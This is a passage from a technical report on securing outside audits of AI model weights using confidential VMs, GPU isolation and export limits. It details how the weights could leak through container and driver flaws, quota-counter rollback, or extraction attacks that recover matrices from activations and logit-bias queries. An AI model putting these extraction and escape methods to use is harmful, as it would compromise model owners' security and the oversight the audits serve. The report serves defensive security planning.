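4. They open an encrypted connection, and each proves that it holds the private key matching its report.

Checking this evidence correctly is hard. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could substitute a malicious machine if the verifier handles the signature wrongly. In NVIDIA's reference implementation, a service from the security company Fortanix checks a VM and then issues it a certificate. The two VMs could then just check each other's certificates, but both sides would have to trust the service's operator, who could certify an impostor.

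The researcher learns from these checks that the weight VM is running the agreed inference software. The owner learns that the activations will go to a protected research VM that started from an agreed image, but not which scripts the researcher will run there. The owner can accept not knowing the scripts because the research VM never receives the weights.

A second confidential VM is also better for the owner than sending activations to the researcher's laptop, because the researcher can analyse large amounts of data inside the VM and take away only a small result. If the researcher has root access, only a gateway outside the research VM can enforce that limit on what leaves.

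### What a break-in to the research VM yields

The owner should assume that hostile code will take over the research VM. The attacker can then copy every activation and answer that VM has received, and can send the VM that holds the weights any request the researcher is allowed to make. If several researchers share a research VM, the attacker also gets their prompts, code and results, so each researcher should have a separate one.

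None of this gives the attacker the weights, because the processor keeps the two VMs' memory apart. Any GPU in the research VM is separate from the model's, so leftover data in GPU memory and shared keys on the GPU link are no longer a problem. The key service would reject a request from the research VM for the model's key, because the VM's measurements would not match the policy.

The owner has to write that policy carefully, because a rule that accepted any genuine confidential VM would let the researcher obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks. The attacker starts an old version of the protected software that has a known flaw, obtains the key because the policy still lists that version, and then exploits the flaw. To prevent this, the owner has to remove old versions from the policy promptly.

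The code in the weight VM that reads incoming requests is the most direct remaining route to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list bugs in such code among the flaws that could let an attacker run programs inside the protected environment. But this code is a much smaller target than a shared VM, where hostile code can make hundreds of different system calls and perhaps reach the GPU driver. A program that accepts only a few simple kinds of request can be short enough for the owner to check thoroughly.

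Two VMs on one physical server may still share processor caches, and NVIDIA's guarantee excludes side channels. Using two servers removes that risk but costs more.

### Splitting one GPU between two VMs

Some researchers need a GPU for their own analysis. Sharing one GPU between the two VMs would be cheaper than adding a second, and NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature looks suitable. It divides a GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own memory, cache and compute cores. Programs in different instances run at the same time, and a failure in one doesn't affect the others.

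NVIDIA has been inconsistent about whether MIG works in confidential mode. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user cited a figure labelled "Confidential computing for multiple tenants per GPU" in the 2023 white paper and asked whether NVIDIA supported this. Someone replied that the hardware might be capable of it, but said they had not tried it.

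In another thread, *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user reported being unable to turn on MIG on a GPU in confidential mode, although MIG had worked on that GPU before. The reply was "Regardless of advertising, MIG + CC is not currently supported." Someone later asked whether a product page meant that this had changed, but got no answer.

On that page, NVIDIA advertises that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs isolate up to seven instances with confidential computing. Its technical documents don't support this claim. The August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list only whole GPUs among the supported features. NVIDIA's reference implementation, last updated in June 2026, mentions "MIG/vGPU restrictions" without explaining them (vGPU is another way to share a GPU between VMs). In its Kubernetes design, NVIDIA installs the program that manages MIG on ordinary servers but not on confidential ones.

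An owner planning an audit in late 2026 should therefore treat combining MIG with confidential computing as unsupported on Hopper and Blackwell, even if the chips are capable of it. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has both features, but the product page's claim about combining them covers only Hopper and Blackwell.

Even if the combination worked, it would suit only fairly small models. The product page gives sizes for four Blackwell systems. The largest instance short of a whole GPU has between 90 and 139 GB of memory, depending on the system, so none could hold the 140 GB of weights in the 70-billion-parameter example.

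Sharing a GPU inside one confidential VM is no easier. The August 2025 notes list the Multi-Process Service as unsupported in confidential mode. They also rule out CUDA's usual method for passing GPU memory between processes when one VM has eight Hopper GPUs. A broker that confined a researcher's program in the weight VM would have to work around both limits.

### Which VMs can have which GPUs

NVIDIA's documents appear to conflict on how whole GPUs can be assigned. According to the August 2025 notes, NVIDIA added support for several confidential VMs on one Hopper server, each with one GPU. *Supported Platforms*, an NVIDIA page for users of confidential containers, instead requires all of a server's GPUs to go to one confidential VM "for both single and multi GPU Passthrough". (Passthrough gives a VM direct control of a physical GPU.) Taken literally, this requirement would prevent a research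 VM from having its own GPU on the same server.

The page has probably merged two rules by mistake. In its overview of the same container system, NVIDIA requires every GPU on the server to be in confidential mode, but only multi-GPU passthrough requires assigning them all to the same VM. The system's *Release Notes* give the same narrower rule, and NVIDIA's known-limitations page refers readers to the overview for the current list. The broader wording would also rule out single-GPU passthrough on an eight-GPU server, although NVIDIA lists it as supported.

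| Assignment | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU to each confidential VM | Supported, with several VMs on a server | Supported, though the 2025 notes mention several VMs on a server only for Hopper |
| All of a server's GPUs to one confidential VM | Supported | Supported in the container system |
| Seven GPUs to one VM and one to another | Not supported | Not supported |
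| Part of a GPU to each VM | Advertised, but not in the lists of supported features | Advertised, but not in the lists of supported features |

If a model needs more than one GPU, the weight VM takes up the whole server, and a research VM with a GPU needs another server. A 70-billion-parameter model fits on one B200, which has 180 GB of memory, so the two VMs could probably share a server, each with its own GPU.

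Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between them. But the container system's list of validated GPUs stops at Blackwell, and its rules for assigning GPUs don't cover how to divide such a rack between parties who distrust each other.

### How much traffic activations create

Every activation the researcher wants now has to travel between machines. Consider a model with 80 layers and a hidden size (the length of its residual stream) of 8,192. At two bytes per number, the traffic is

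8,192 × 2 bytes = 16 KB per token per layer, and

16 KB × 80 layers ≈ 1.3 MB per token.

The server on which NVIDIA validated its reference implementation has four 400-gigabit network adapters, each able to carry at most 50 GB per second. The real rate would be lower, because confidential mode doesn't work with GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets a network adapter read GPU memory directly. The activations have to pass through each VM's main memory and be decrypted and re-encrypted on the way.

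For a cautious estimate, the table also uses the 0.41 GB per second that Mai and colleagues measured through an encrypted buffer in their Honeycomb prototype. The table's times are for one million tokens, or 2,000 prompts of 500 tokens each.

| Activations sent | Size | At 50 GB per second | At 0.41 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 16.4 GB | 0.3 seconds | 40 seconds |
| All 80 layers | 1.31 TB | 26 seconds | 53 minutes |

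These delays are tolerable for a study that only records activations. They matter more for experiments that change activations while the model runs, because the model has to wait for the researcher's code at each layer they change. If a round trip took half a millisecond, intervening at all 80 layers would add 40 milliseconds to each new token, or 20 seconds to a 500-token answer. Intervening at one layer would add a quarter of a second to the same answer.

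The encryption between the GPUs and the processor needs a unique number for each transfer. NVIDIA warns that heavy traffic on an eight-GPU Hopper server can use up the supply of these numbers. Transfers then fail until someone restarts the VM.

A fast connection also makes the weights quicker to steal. An attacker who took over the weight VM could send 140 GB of weights to the research VM in under three seconds over a 50 GB per second link.

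### Weight enclaves and secure rooms

The strict form assumes that attackers may have the resources of a major state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of rules for such cases. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for protecting model weights. The draft comes from a nonprofit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

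Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in a "weight enclave", a group of machines on an isolated network inside one building, rather than in a confidential VM. Any system that needs direct access to the weights must be in the enclave, including systems for interpretability research. Systems there may run only software that the organisation has tested and signed. The rules also ban interactive coding environments, so a researcher couldn't open a notebook there and try out ideas.

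Hardware at the edge of the weight enclave limits how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be practical even if nobody noticed. The draft doesn't give a figure for the limit. Anything too large for the connection has to leave on encrypted drives. This limit relies on a model being much larger than the outputs people need from it, which is true for chat but not for all research. In the 80-layer example, full activations for about 107,000 tokens are as large as the model's 140 GB of weights.

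Thiergart and colleagues warn that even with signed software, an attacker could combine individually harmless operations to send out secrets. OpenMined's allow-list and flexible research interfaces have the same weakness. They suggest firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, or larger GPU programs that somebody has checked as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either would work for interpretability research.

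A larger network surrounds the weight enclave. It is also cut off from the internet, but code can run there without a full human review. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind experiments that AI models write and run in confined machines with few privileges. An outside researcher's program could presumably run there too. This would resemble the arrangement with two confidential VMs, but the link between the larger network and the enclave would be much slower.

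The researcher couldn't connect from home, though. Every computer on this network has to be in a "Red Zone", a secure area modelled on the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier shielded against radio signals, and there are normally no windows. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone. Anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort, and the organisation logs everything they do.

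The draft has no separate rules for outside auditors, and some of its general rules would obstruct an audit. All outside data, including test prompts, must stay in quarantine until it passes automatic screening, and a person must review at least a sample of what the screening flags. The draft treats jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) as malicious code, so an auditor's best test questions could be held in quarantine, where the owner's staff might read them. An audit with secret questions would need an exception to the screening rule.

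### Who controls an audit on the owner's site

Critics can object that such a site gives control of the audit back to the company being audited. The owner decides which code to sign, and its staff escort the researcher and may read the prompts. The owner could delay an awkward experiment on security grounds, or work out which fault the researcher suspects and fix only that one. Even the secure room is approved by the owner's security chief or site manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

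Defenders of secure sites can reply that an owner who controls the building need not control the audit. Bank supervisors, for example, examine banks on site, but the law determines what they may see. An AI audit could likewise have published rules for accepting code, a deadline for each decision and an independent person to settle disputes. The owner would have to explain every refusal in writing. Attestation could show the researcher that the approved code ran unchanged.

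This is a good reply if someone other than the owner can enforce those rules. The US companies' December 2026 pledges are voluntary and leave each company to hire its own auditor, so if the owner refuses an auditor's experiment, the auditor may have nobody to appeal to.

The objection is weaker against the arrangement with two confidential VMs, where the researcher's code and analysis can stay private and the owner doesn't have to approve each new program. But as with any restricted interface, the owner still chooses which requests the weight VM answers, and the researcher has to trust the answers.

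## Whether software boundaries hold against hostile code

Whether a researcher's code can safely share a confidential VM with the weights depends on how well software barriers withstand attack. Some people would confine the code inside the VM because they think a small, carefully checked barrier can be strong enough. Others would put the code on another machine because they expect any barrier inside the VM to fail eventually, and they can cite many that have.

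Both camps agree that an attacker who takes over the kernel that manages the GPU can reach the weights. Gu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about NVIDIA's confidential mode and add that known attacks on the GPU itself become "particularly critical" once the kernel is compromised. The camps disagree about how hard it is to take over the kernel.

### Containers

Three serious flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a GPU, became public in less than ten months. Each has a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue, and a severity score out of 10. The GPU Operator in the table is a related NVIDIA program for Kubernetes servers.

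| Flaw | Disclosed | Severity | Versions affected | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Toolkit up to 1.16.1, GPU Operator up to 24.6.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | Toolkit before 1.17.4, GPU Operator before 24.9.2 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Toolkit up to 1.17.7, GPU Operator up to 25.3.0 | 1.17.8 |

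Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered CVE-2024-0132, a vulnerability in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned that a hostile program could use it to escape its container and take complete control of the host. NVIDIA released a fix 26 days after receiving the report, according to The Stack, and CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) told administrators to update immediately.

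The fix was incomplete. In October 2024, Trend Micro, another security company, found that a container could still reach the host's files under the default settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) gives 12 February 2025 as the date the remaining flaw was publicly recorded, four and a half months after the original fix. By April, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* listed a proof-of-concept attack.

The July 2025 flaw affected every toolkit version up to 1.17.7 in at least one mode of operation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Those versions include both earlier fixes, so a weight owner who installed every update on the day it came out could still have been relying on a toolkit with a critical flaw. The record listed no known attacks the day after disclosure, but it rated an attack as easy and as requiring few privileges.

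On an ordinary server, all three flaws let code escape from a container to the host. In a confidential VM, the guest's operating system runs the containers, so code that escapes a container reaches the guest. That code is still confined to the VM, which protects the operator but not the weight owner, whose weights are in the same VM.

The owner could avoid some of this risk by building the container image, the package of files from which a container starts. Wiz describes an attacker who controls the image, and INCIBE's record also refers to a crafted image. BeyondMachines lists any service that lets users load their own images as exposed to the July 2025 flaw. A researcher who could only add scripts to an image the owner had built would have found these flaws harder to exploit. That restriction would not help against flaws that a running program can exploit.

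Software built specifically as a sandbox has also failed. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 NVIDIA fixed CVE-2026-65093, an escape from its OpenShell sandbox with a severity score of 9.9. The same update fixed a high-severity flaw that let a program bypass OpenShell's network rules on Linux. In an audit, such a bypass could be as harmful as an escape, because the network rules are supposed to keep stolen data from leaving.

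### GPU drivers

A researcher's program may be able to attack the GPU driver directly, without first escaping its container. Part of the driver runs inside the guest kernel with full privileges and takes requests from any program allowed to use the GPU. A flaw in that part can let an ordinary program take control of the kernel.

NVIDIA publishes driver flaws in regular security bulletins. In October 2025, it fixed flaws in three branches of its Linux driver with versions 535.274.02, 570.195.03 and 580.95.05. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* reported no known attacks. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported that NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws across its Windows and Linux products in May 2026. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8, and the UAE Cyber Security Council places it in the Linux driver.

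In *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), OSG judged the Linux driver flaws the most relevant part of the May bulletin and listed three affected driver branches, R535, R580 and R595. OSG is a consortium that shares computing clusters among scientists, so its members already run other people's programs on their machines.

A much larger bulletin followed on 30 September 2026. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 114 flaws, 98 of them in the GPU driver (63 high severity and 35 medium). The driver flaws affected the kernel layer and firmware, among other parts. The count includes Windows, so not all of these flaws would matter to an audit. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) also describes the release as being for three GPU generations older than Hopper, although Security NEXT mentions no such limit. The fixed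 Linux versions include 615.71.09.

The flaw whose conditions most closely match an audit was reported on 7 December 2026. *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026) reports that CVE-2026-65152 lets a local user without administrator rights modify memory that should be read-only. The user needs access to the GPU's device interfaces, which a researcher's container has if it is allowed to use the GPU. NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.8, lists running code and gaining privileges among its possible effects, and fixed it in versions 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04.

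In this case, the boundary between a user's program and the guest kernel failed. A program without access to the GPU's device interfaces couldn't have used the flaw. This supports having a broker hold the GPU, because the researcher's program would then lack that access. But the broker would still pass the researcher's GPU programs to the same driver after checking them, so a flaw that a valid-looking GPU program could trigger would remain a danger.

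### Customers who share a GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG), which splits a GPU into partitions, has a shorter record of disclosed flaws. CVE-2026-24197, a flaw in how the Linux driver manages partitions, could corrupt data or freeze the GPU when someone rearranged the partitions, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197*. Its severity score was only 6.5 because the harm was a loss of service and the scoring assumes that no secrets leak. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* lists the first fixed data-centre versions as 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05. Academic work is more worrying for secrecy, as Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zhang et al. (a different team from Erebor's) on isolation problems between MIG partitions.

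NVIDIA's other method, vGPU, shares a GPU among VMs through a manager program on the host. Wang and Oswald consider it better isolated than the Multi-Process Service because each VM gets its own GPU address space. But the manager has had serious flaws. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists one that NVIDIA disclosed in August 2025 and that might let a malicious guest run code in the manager. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026) describes another with a similar effect, in versions up to the March 2026 release. The most severe of the 114 flaws in the September bulletin, CVE-2026-47574, was also in the Linux vGPU manager and scored 9.9.

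According to GCVE, a milder flaw from August 2025 let a guest VM read activity figures for the whole GPU, which other VMs' work could influence. A researcher might use these figures to learn when the model was busy, but that is much less serious than reading its weights.

None of this directly affects a confidential VM that has a whole GPU, since no other VM shares that GPU and NVIDIA doesn't list MIG among the supported features of confidential mode. The vGPU flaws are still useful for comparing one shared VM with two separate ones. A malicious guest that breaks out through the vGPU manager reaches the host. The processor already protects the weight VM from the host, so an attacker who escaped from a research VM would need another flaw, in that protection, to read the weights. If the research code and the weights share a VM, an attacker who takes over its kernel can read the weights without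 another flaw.

Researchers have found flaws in the processors' protection too. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX, all published between 2022 and 2026, and note that fixing them requires prompt firmware and microcode updates. If the operator helped the researcher, one such flaw might be enough to break that protection. But a design that confines code inside the VM relies on the same processors, so it would face this risk in addition to its own.

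### What the record cannot show

The list of disclosed MIG flaws is short, which could mean that the partitions are strong or that few people can examine them. Wang and Oswald point out that NVIDIA typically keeps its drivers proprietary, so people who study attacks on its GPUs often have to reverse engineer the design. NVIDIA does publish the source of its Linux kernel modules, but Gu and colleagues found that most elements of confidential mode remain closed.

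Most of these flaws were found on ordinary systems, and some might be harmless in confidential mode, which turns off several features. Many probably still apply, because the guest runs NVIDIA's standard Linux driver. One of the two guests that Gu and colleagues tested in confidential mode ran driver 570.86.15, which predates NVIDIA's October 2025 fixes to that driver branch.

Severity scores are an imperfect guide for a weight owner because they measure general damage. A flaw that lets someone crash a server can outrank one that leaks a small amount of memory, but the leak would be far worse for the owner if that memory contained the decryption key.

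The most useful evidence would be a test in which a hostile researcher attacks a confined GPU program inside a confidential VM, but nobody appears to have published one. A developer could run such a test without risking valuable weights by loading an open model, hiding a secret random number among its weights, and offering a prize to anyone who extracted the number. If many skilled attackers failed, that would not prove the barrier safe, but it would be much better evidence about this arrangement than flaws in other software are.

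### How much code each barrier trusts

People who favour confinement can accept the whole record and still defend their position. The failures were in large, general-purpose programs, and their proposal is to stop relying on those programs. The designs that researchers have measured differ enormously in size:

| Barrier | Code that has to stop the researcher's program | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
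| Process or container | Linux kernel, GPU driver and container tools | More than 31 million for Linux alone |
| Veil's monitor, at the top privilege level | The monitor and its services | About 4,100 |
| Erebor's monitor, which needs no extra privilege level | The monitor | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Honeycomb, which checks GPU programs | Its validator and other trusted code | About 83,000 |
| Nested or separate VM | The hypervisor interface and the program that reads requests | Varies with the hypervisor and the permitted requests |

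Veil's monitor is about 7,500 times smaller than Linux, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because any one server uses only part of Linux. Honeycomb compares its system only with the kernel and driver code it replaced, roughly 1.5 million lines. Veil's monitor is about 360 times smaller than that code, which still makes it much easier to check.

Wang and Oswald warn against comparing two designs by size alone. A smaller program usually has fewer flaws, but the programs counted above do different jobs. Veil's 4,100 lines protect main memory but don't control GPU programs. Honeycomb does control GPU programs, but it needs far more code. The counts also leave out the processor's firmware, which all of these designs depend on.

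The risk also depends on how much of the trusted code the researcher can reach. A hostile program in a container can try thousands of unusual requests on the kernel until one triggers a flaw. If the same kernel runs in the owner's partition or in a separate weight VM, the researcher can exploit a flaw only if a permitted request can trigger it. Two designs with the same number of lines of trusted code could therefore have very different chances of failing.

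This helps the confinement camp as long as researchers send only data. It helps less once they send GPU programs, because the driver must load that code and the GPU must run it. Using separate machines avoids the problem because researchers run their GPU programs on their own GPU. They lose direct, fast access to the model but can no longer attack the software that manages the GPU holding the weights.

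### What AI-found flaws change

In 2026, AI systems began finding software flaws in large numbers. Over the same period, the number of flaws listed in NVIDIA's bulletins rose from 14 in May to 114 in September. Neither Security NEXT nor HardverFokusz.hu credits AI with finding them, and a change in how NVIDIA groups its fixes could explain part of the increase. Even so, one bulletin listed 98 flaws in the driver, which shows that many had gone undiscovered.

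A hostile researcher can now ask an AI system to search the Linux kernel and the public parts of NVIDIA's driver for exploitable flaws. Attestation makes the search easier by revealing exactly which versions the VM is running. An attacker can also use each new security bulletin for hints on how to attack systems that haven't installed the fix.

A confidential VM is slow to update because the owner must approve a new image for each new driver and restart the model. An owner who runs only its own code might reasonably wait a few days to update after a driver bulletin. If an outside researcher's GPU program runs in the same VM, the owner should stop the work until the new image is ready. An audit that lasted from September to early December 2026 would have been interrupted at least twice for this reason.

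The same AI systems can help the owner, and they help most when the code is small. Suppose two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in both lists. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the total number is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two searches of a large driver each find 20 flaws and only four appear in both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 4 = 100. The searches have found 36 different flaws, so about 64 remain. If two searches of a small monitor each find the same six flaws, the estimate is six, and the owner can fix them all. The estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same flaws, as two similar AI models might. Even so, repeated searches of a 4,100-line program can eventually stop finding flaws, and a program of that size is also a realistic candidate for a mathematical proof that it meets its specification.

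AI therefore makes ordinary containers a worse choice and small monitors a better one. It helps less in choosing between a monitor and a second machine, because the code that separates GPU programs includes NVIDIA's closed firmware, which neither the owner nor the researcher can search for bugs as thoroughly as NVIDIA can. For weights that a well-funded attacker would want, a second machine is currently safer. Confining the code on the same machine makes sense when an experiment can't run any other way and the owner accepts a barrier that nobody has publicly tested.

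## How much of the weights can leave through permitted results

Even a barrier that never failed would have to let results out, and those results depend on the weights, whether they are scores from approved code, activations from a restricted interface, or a confined program's own analysis. A researcher who collects enough results may be able to calculate some of the weights without breaking a rule or exploiting a flaw.

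### Solving for a matrix

Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to give the output y = Wx. If the rows of W are (3, 1) and (2, 4), the input (1, 0) gives (3, 2), which is the first column of W, and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 4), which is the second. Anyone who knows those two inputs and sees their outputs has the whole matrix.

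The inputs don't have to be this convenient. A layer that takes n numbers needs n input vectors, as long as none of them is a combination of the others. Put the inputs side by side as the columns of X, and the outputs as the columns of Y:

Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹.

An 8,192 by 8,192 layer has 67 million weights, and 8,192 pairs of inputs and outputs determine all of them. Each token the model processes supplies one pair, so 17 prompts of 500 tokens could be enough. The researcher would have to export about 134 million numbers, half of them inputs and half outputs. A researcher who chose the inputs by steering already knows them and needs to export only the 67 million outputs, as many as there are weights.

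Allowing researchers to export only activations therefore does not by itself protect the weights. But two practical limits make the calculation harder than it looks.

Rounding is one limit on what the thief can recover. Suppose the inputs to the tiny matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The outputs are (3, 2) and (3.01, 2.04), and their difference reveals the second column. If the interface rounds to one decimal place, both outputs become (3.0, 2.0) and the second column seems to be zero. Activations from real prompts tend to resemble each other, so rounding hides part of the matrix. Extra input-output pairs help the thief, but steering helps more because it lets the thief choose inputs that are far apart.

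What can leak also depends on which points in the model the interface exposes. Each transformer layer contains several matrices with nonlinear steps between them. The tool in the GLM-5.1 demonstration, vllm-lens, captures only the residual stream, which shows the input and output of a whole layer but not of any single matrix inside it. The exception is the model's last matrix, whose input is the final residual stream after a simple rescaling and whose output is the scores used to pick the next token. If an interface returned both, researchers could work out that matrix.

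### What outsiders took from production models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered that last matrix without seeing any activations, using OpenAI's ordinary paid services with the company's permission.

The model's last matrix turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In most models h is a few thousand and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Every list of scores is a combination of the same h basic lists, whatever the prompt. An attacker who collects the lists for more than h random prompts can find h by counting how many of them are linearly independent. A singular value decomposition of the same lists then gives the matrix, apart from an unknown h by h mixing of its columns.

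OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a "logit bias". Carlini and colleagues used this to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference token, and repeated the process until they had covered the vocabulary.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports that OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024 and its babbage model 2,048, and OpenAI confirmed both. Extracting the full final-layer matrix cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting those models' matrices would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

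The theft had no immediate practical consequences, by the team's own account, and they saw no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer.

### Recovering a whole transformer layer

Researchers have since recovered much more than one matrix, though from small models and with much better access than a customer has. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) describes how to recover a feed-forward network, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, from chosen inputs and their outputs. A customer of an ordinary service sees neither, because earlier layers compute the network's input and later layers transform its output, but a permissive research interface could expose both.

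*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes an attack that recovered a complete transformer layer, including attention, normalisation and the feed-forward network. The attacker knows the architecture, chooses the input vectors and sees only the last token's output vector. A researcher who can steer the residual stream before a layer and capture it afterwards has nearly the same access, so hiding the points between the layer's matrices protects its weights less than one might expect.

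The attack first estimates the combined effect of the attention heads, then recovers the feed-forward network, separates the heads, and finally adjusts everything to fit the layer's outputs. The largest test layer had about 1.05 million weights and a width of 256. Even when the target computed in BF16, a coarse 16-bit format common in AI, the reconstructed layer's outputs on new inputs were within 0.82% of the real ones. Some of the original weights can't be identified, because different values produce the same behaviour, but this does little to protect the owner, since the thief still has a layer that works the same way.

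More reassuringly, the attack has to export far more data than it recovers. At the largest size tested, it took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight, and each query returned 256 numbers, so it exported 67 to 120 numbers for every weight recovered. One layer of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers has about 875 million weights, which take up 1.75 GB at two bytes each. Recovering them at 67 two-byte numbers per weight would take 117 GB of results. Nobody has shown that the attack works on a layer that large, and a better attack might need far less data.

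The test layers were also synthetic and had no positional encoding, which gives a real model the order of its tokens. Zheng and colleagues cite a concurrent project that recovered small models with several layers and positional encoding, but it relied on outputs far more precise than a production model computes.

### What a daily export limit achieves

Suppose the owner lets a researcher export 100 MB a day from a model with 700 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 TB, so copying them out would take 14,000 days, or about 38 years. The same limit does much less for smaller secrets:

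| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 16 bits each | 1.4 TB | 38 years |
| All the weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 350 GB | 9.6 years |
| Inputs and outputs that determine one 8,192 by 8,192 matrix | 268 MB | 2.7 days |
| The outputs alone, if the researcher chose the inputs | 134 MB | 1.3 days |
| A fine-tuning update | 168 MB | 1.7 days |
| A description of the architecture | A few kilobytes | Immediately |

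The fine-tuning update is small because developers often store the change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices, as in a LoRA adapter. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, thin matrices of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192 contain 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million. The size in the table is based on an assumed four such updates in each of 80 layers. A fine-tuning update could be worth stealing if the company built its product on a model that anyone can download.

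A single matrix is worth much less. The 700-billion-parameter model has as many weights as about 10,400 matrices of this size, so a thief who took one every 1.3 days would need 38 years to get the whole model.

An export limit is the only control whose guarantee doesn't depend on predicting the thief's method. A file of n bits can convey at most n bits of information about the weights, however it encodes them. Thiergart and colleagues rely on the same limit when they restrict the bandwidth of their weight enclaves.

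But if the limit applies to each researcher separately, the guarantee doesn't cover what several researchers can take out together. Twenty colluding researchers, each allowed 100 MB a day, could take out the full 1.4 TB of weights in under two years. The owner therefore needs a limit on the combined output of all researchers as well as one for each researcher.

Das (2026) warns in *Beyond Attestation*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that an attacker could also reset the quota counter by restoring an older snapshot of the virtual machine. Attestation may not reveal this, because the restored machine still runs the approved software. Das proposes a counter that resists such rollbacks and a single-use authorisation for each release. However, the draft's sample code keeps its count in an ordinary database, which has no hardware protection against rollback. For an audit,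 it would be simpler to keep the counter on a gateway that neither the researcher nor the operator controls.

How low to set the limit depends on how long the weights will stay valuable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks and give a security team time to step in, and leaks so slow that the model may be obsolete before the thief has all of it. At a limit of 100 MB a day, a leak of the full weights falls firmly in the last group, while a leak of a fine-tuning update falls in the middle group at best.

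### Averages, noise and fixed formats

Averaging results seems safer than releasing them one by one, but it protects a linear layer surprisingly little. The average of several outputs is the matrix times the average of the inputs:

(y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n = W × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The thief can therefore use each average as one more pair. The thief must run the model on more text to average over 1,000 prompts, but needs no more exported data. Averages can also expose individual results. A researcher who gets the average for 1,000 prompts and then for 999 of them can find the missing result by subtraction. Aggregation protects the weights much better when it reduces the results to a small count, such as a test score out of 500.

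Adding random noise makes each number less reliable, but a thief can repeat a request and average the results. Averaging 100 results cuts the noise to a tenth. The owner could return the same noise for the same request, but the thief could then vary the inputs and find the matrix that best fits the results. Carlini and colleagues note that enough noise would have stopped their attack, at the risk of making the service less useful.

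Rounding also helps by shrinking the data. Cutting activations from 16 bits to four reduces the information in each by at least three-quarters. A probe for a strong pattern might still work, but a researcher looking for a faint one might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

Fixed result formats remove the obvious places to hide data. Carlini and colleagues tested how far a narrower format would have hindered them, measuring how many queries they needed for each score:

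| What the service returns | Queries per score | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the top five tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Probability of the top token, with only two permitted bias values | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No probabilities, only the chosen token | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing the probabilities made the attack about 15 times more expensive but did not stop it, because the attacker could still adjust the bias and watch when the chosen token changed. Control over the model's inputs mattered more than the detail in its outputs. As one remedy, the team suggested forbidding requests that use both the bias and the probabilities.

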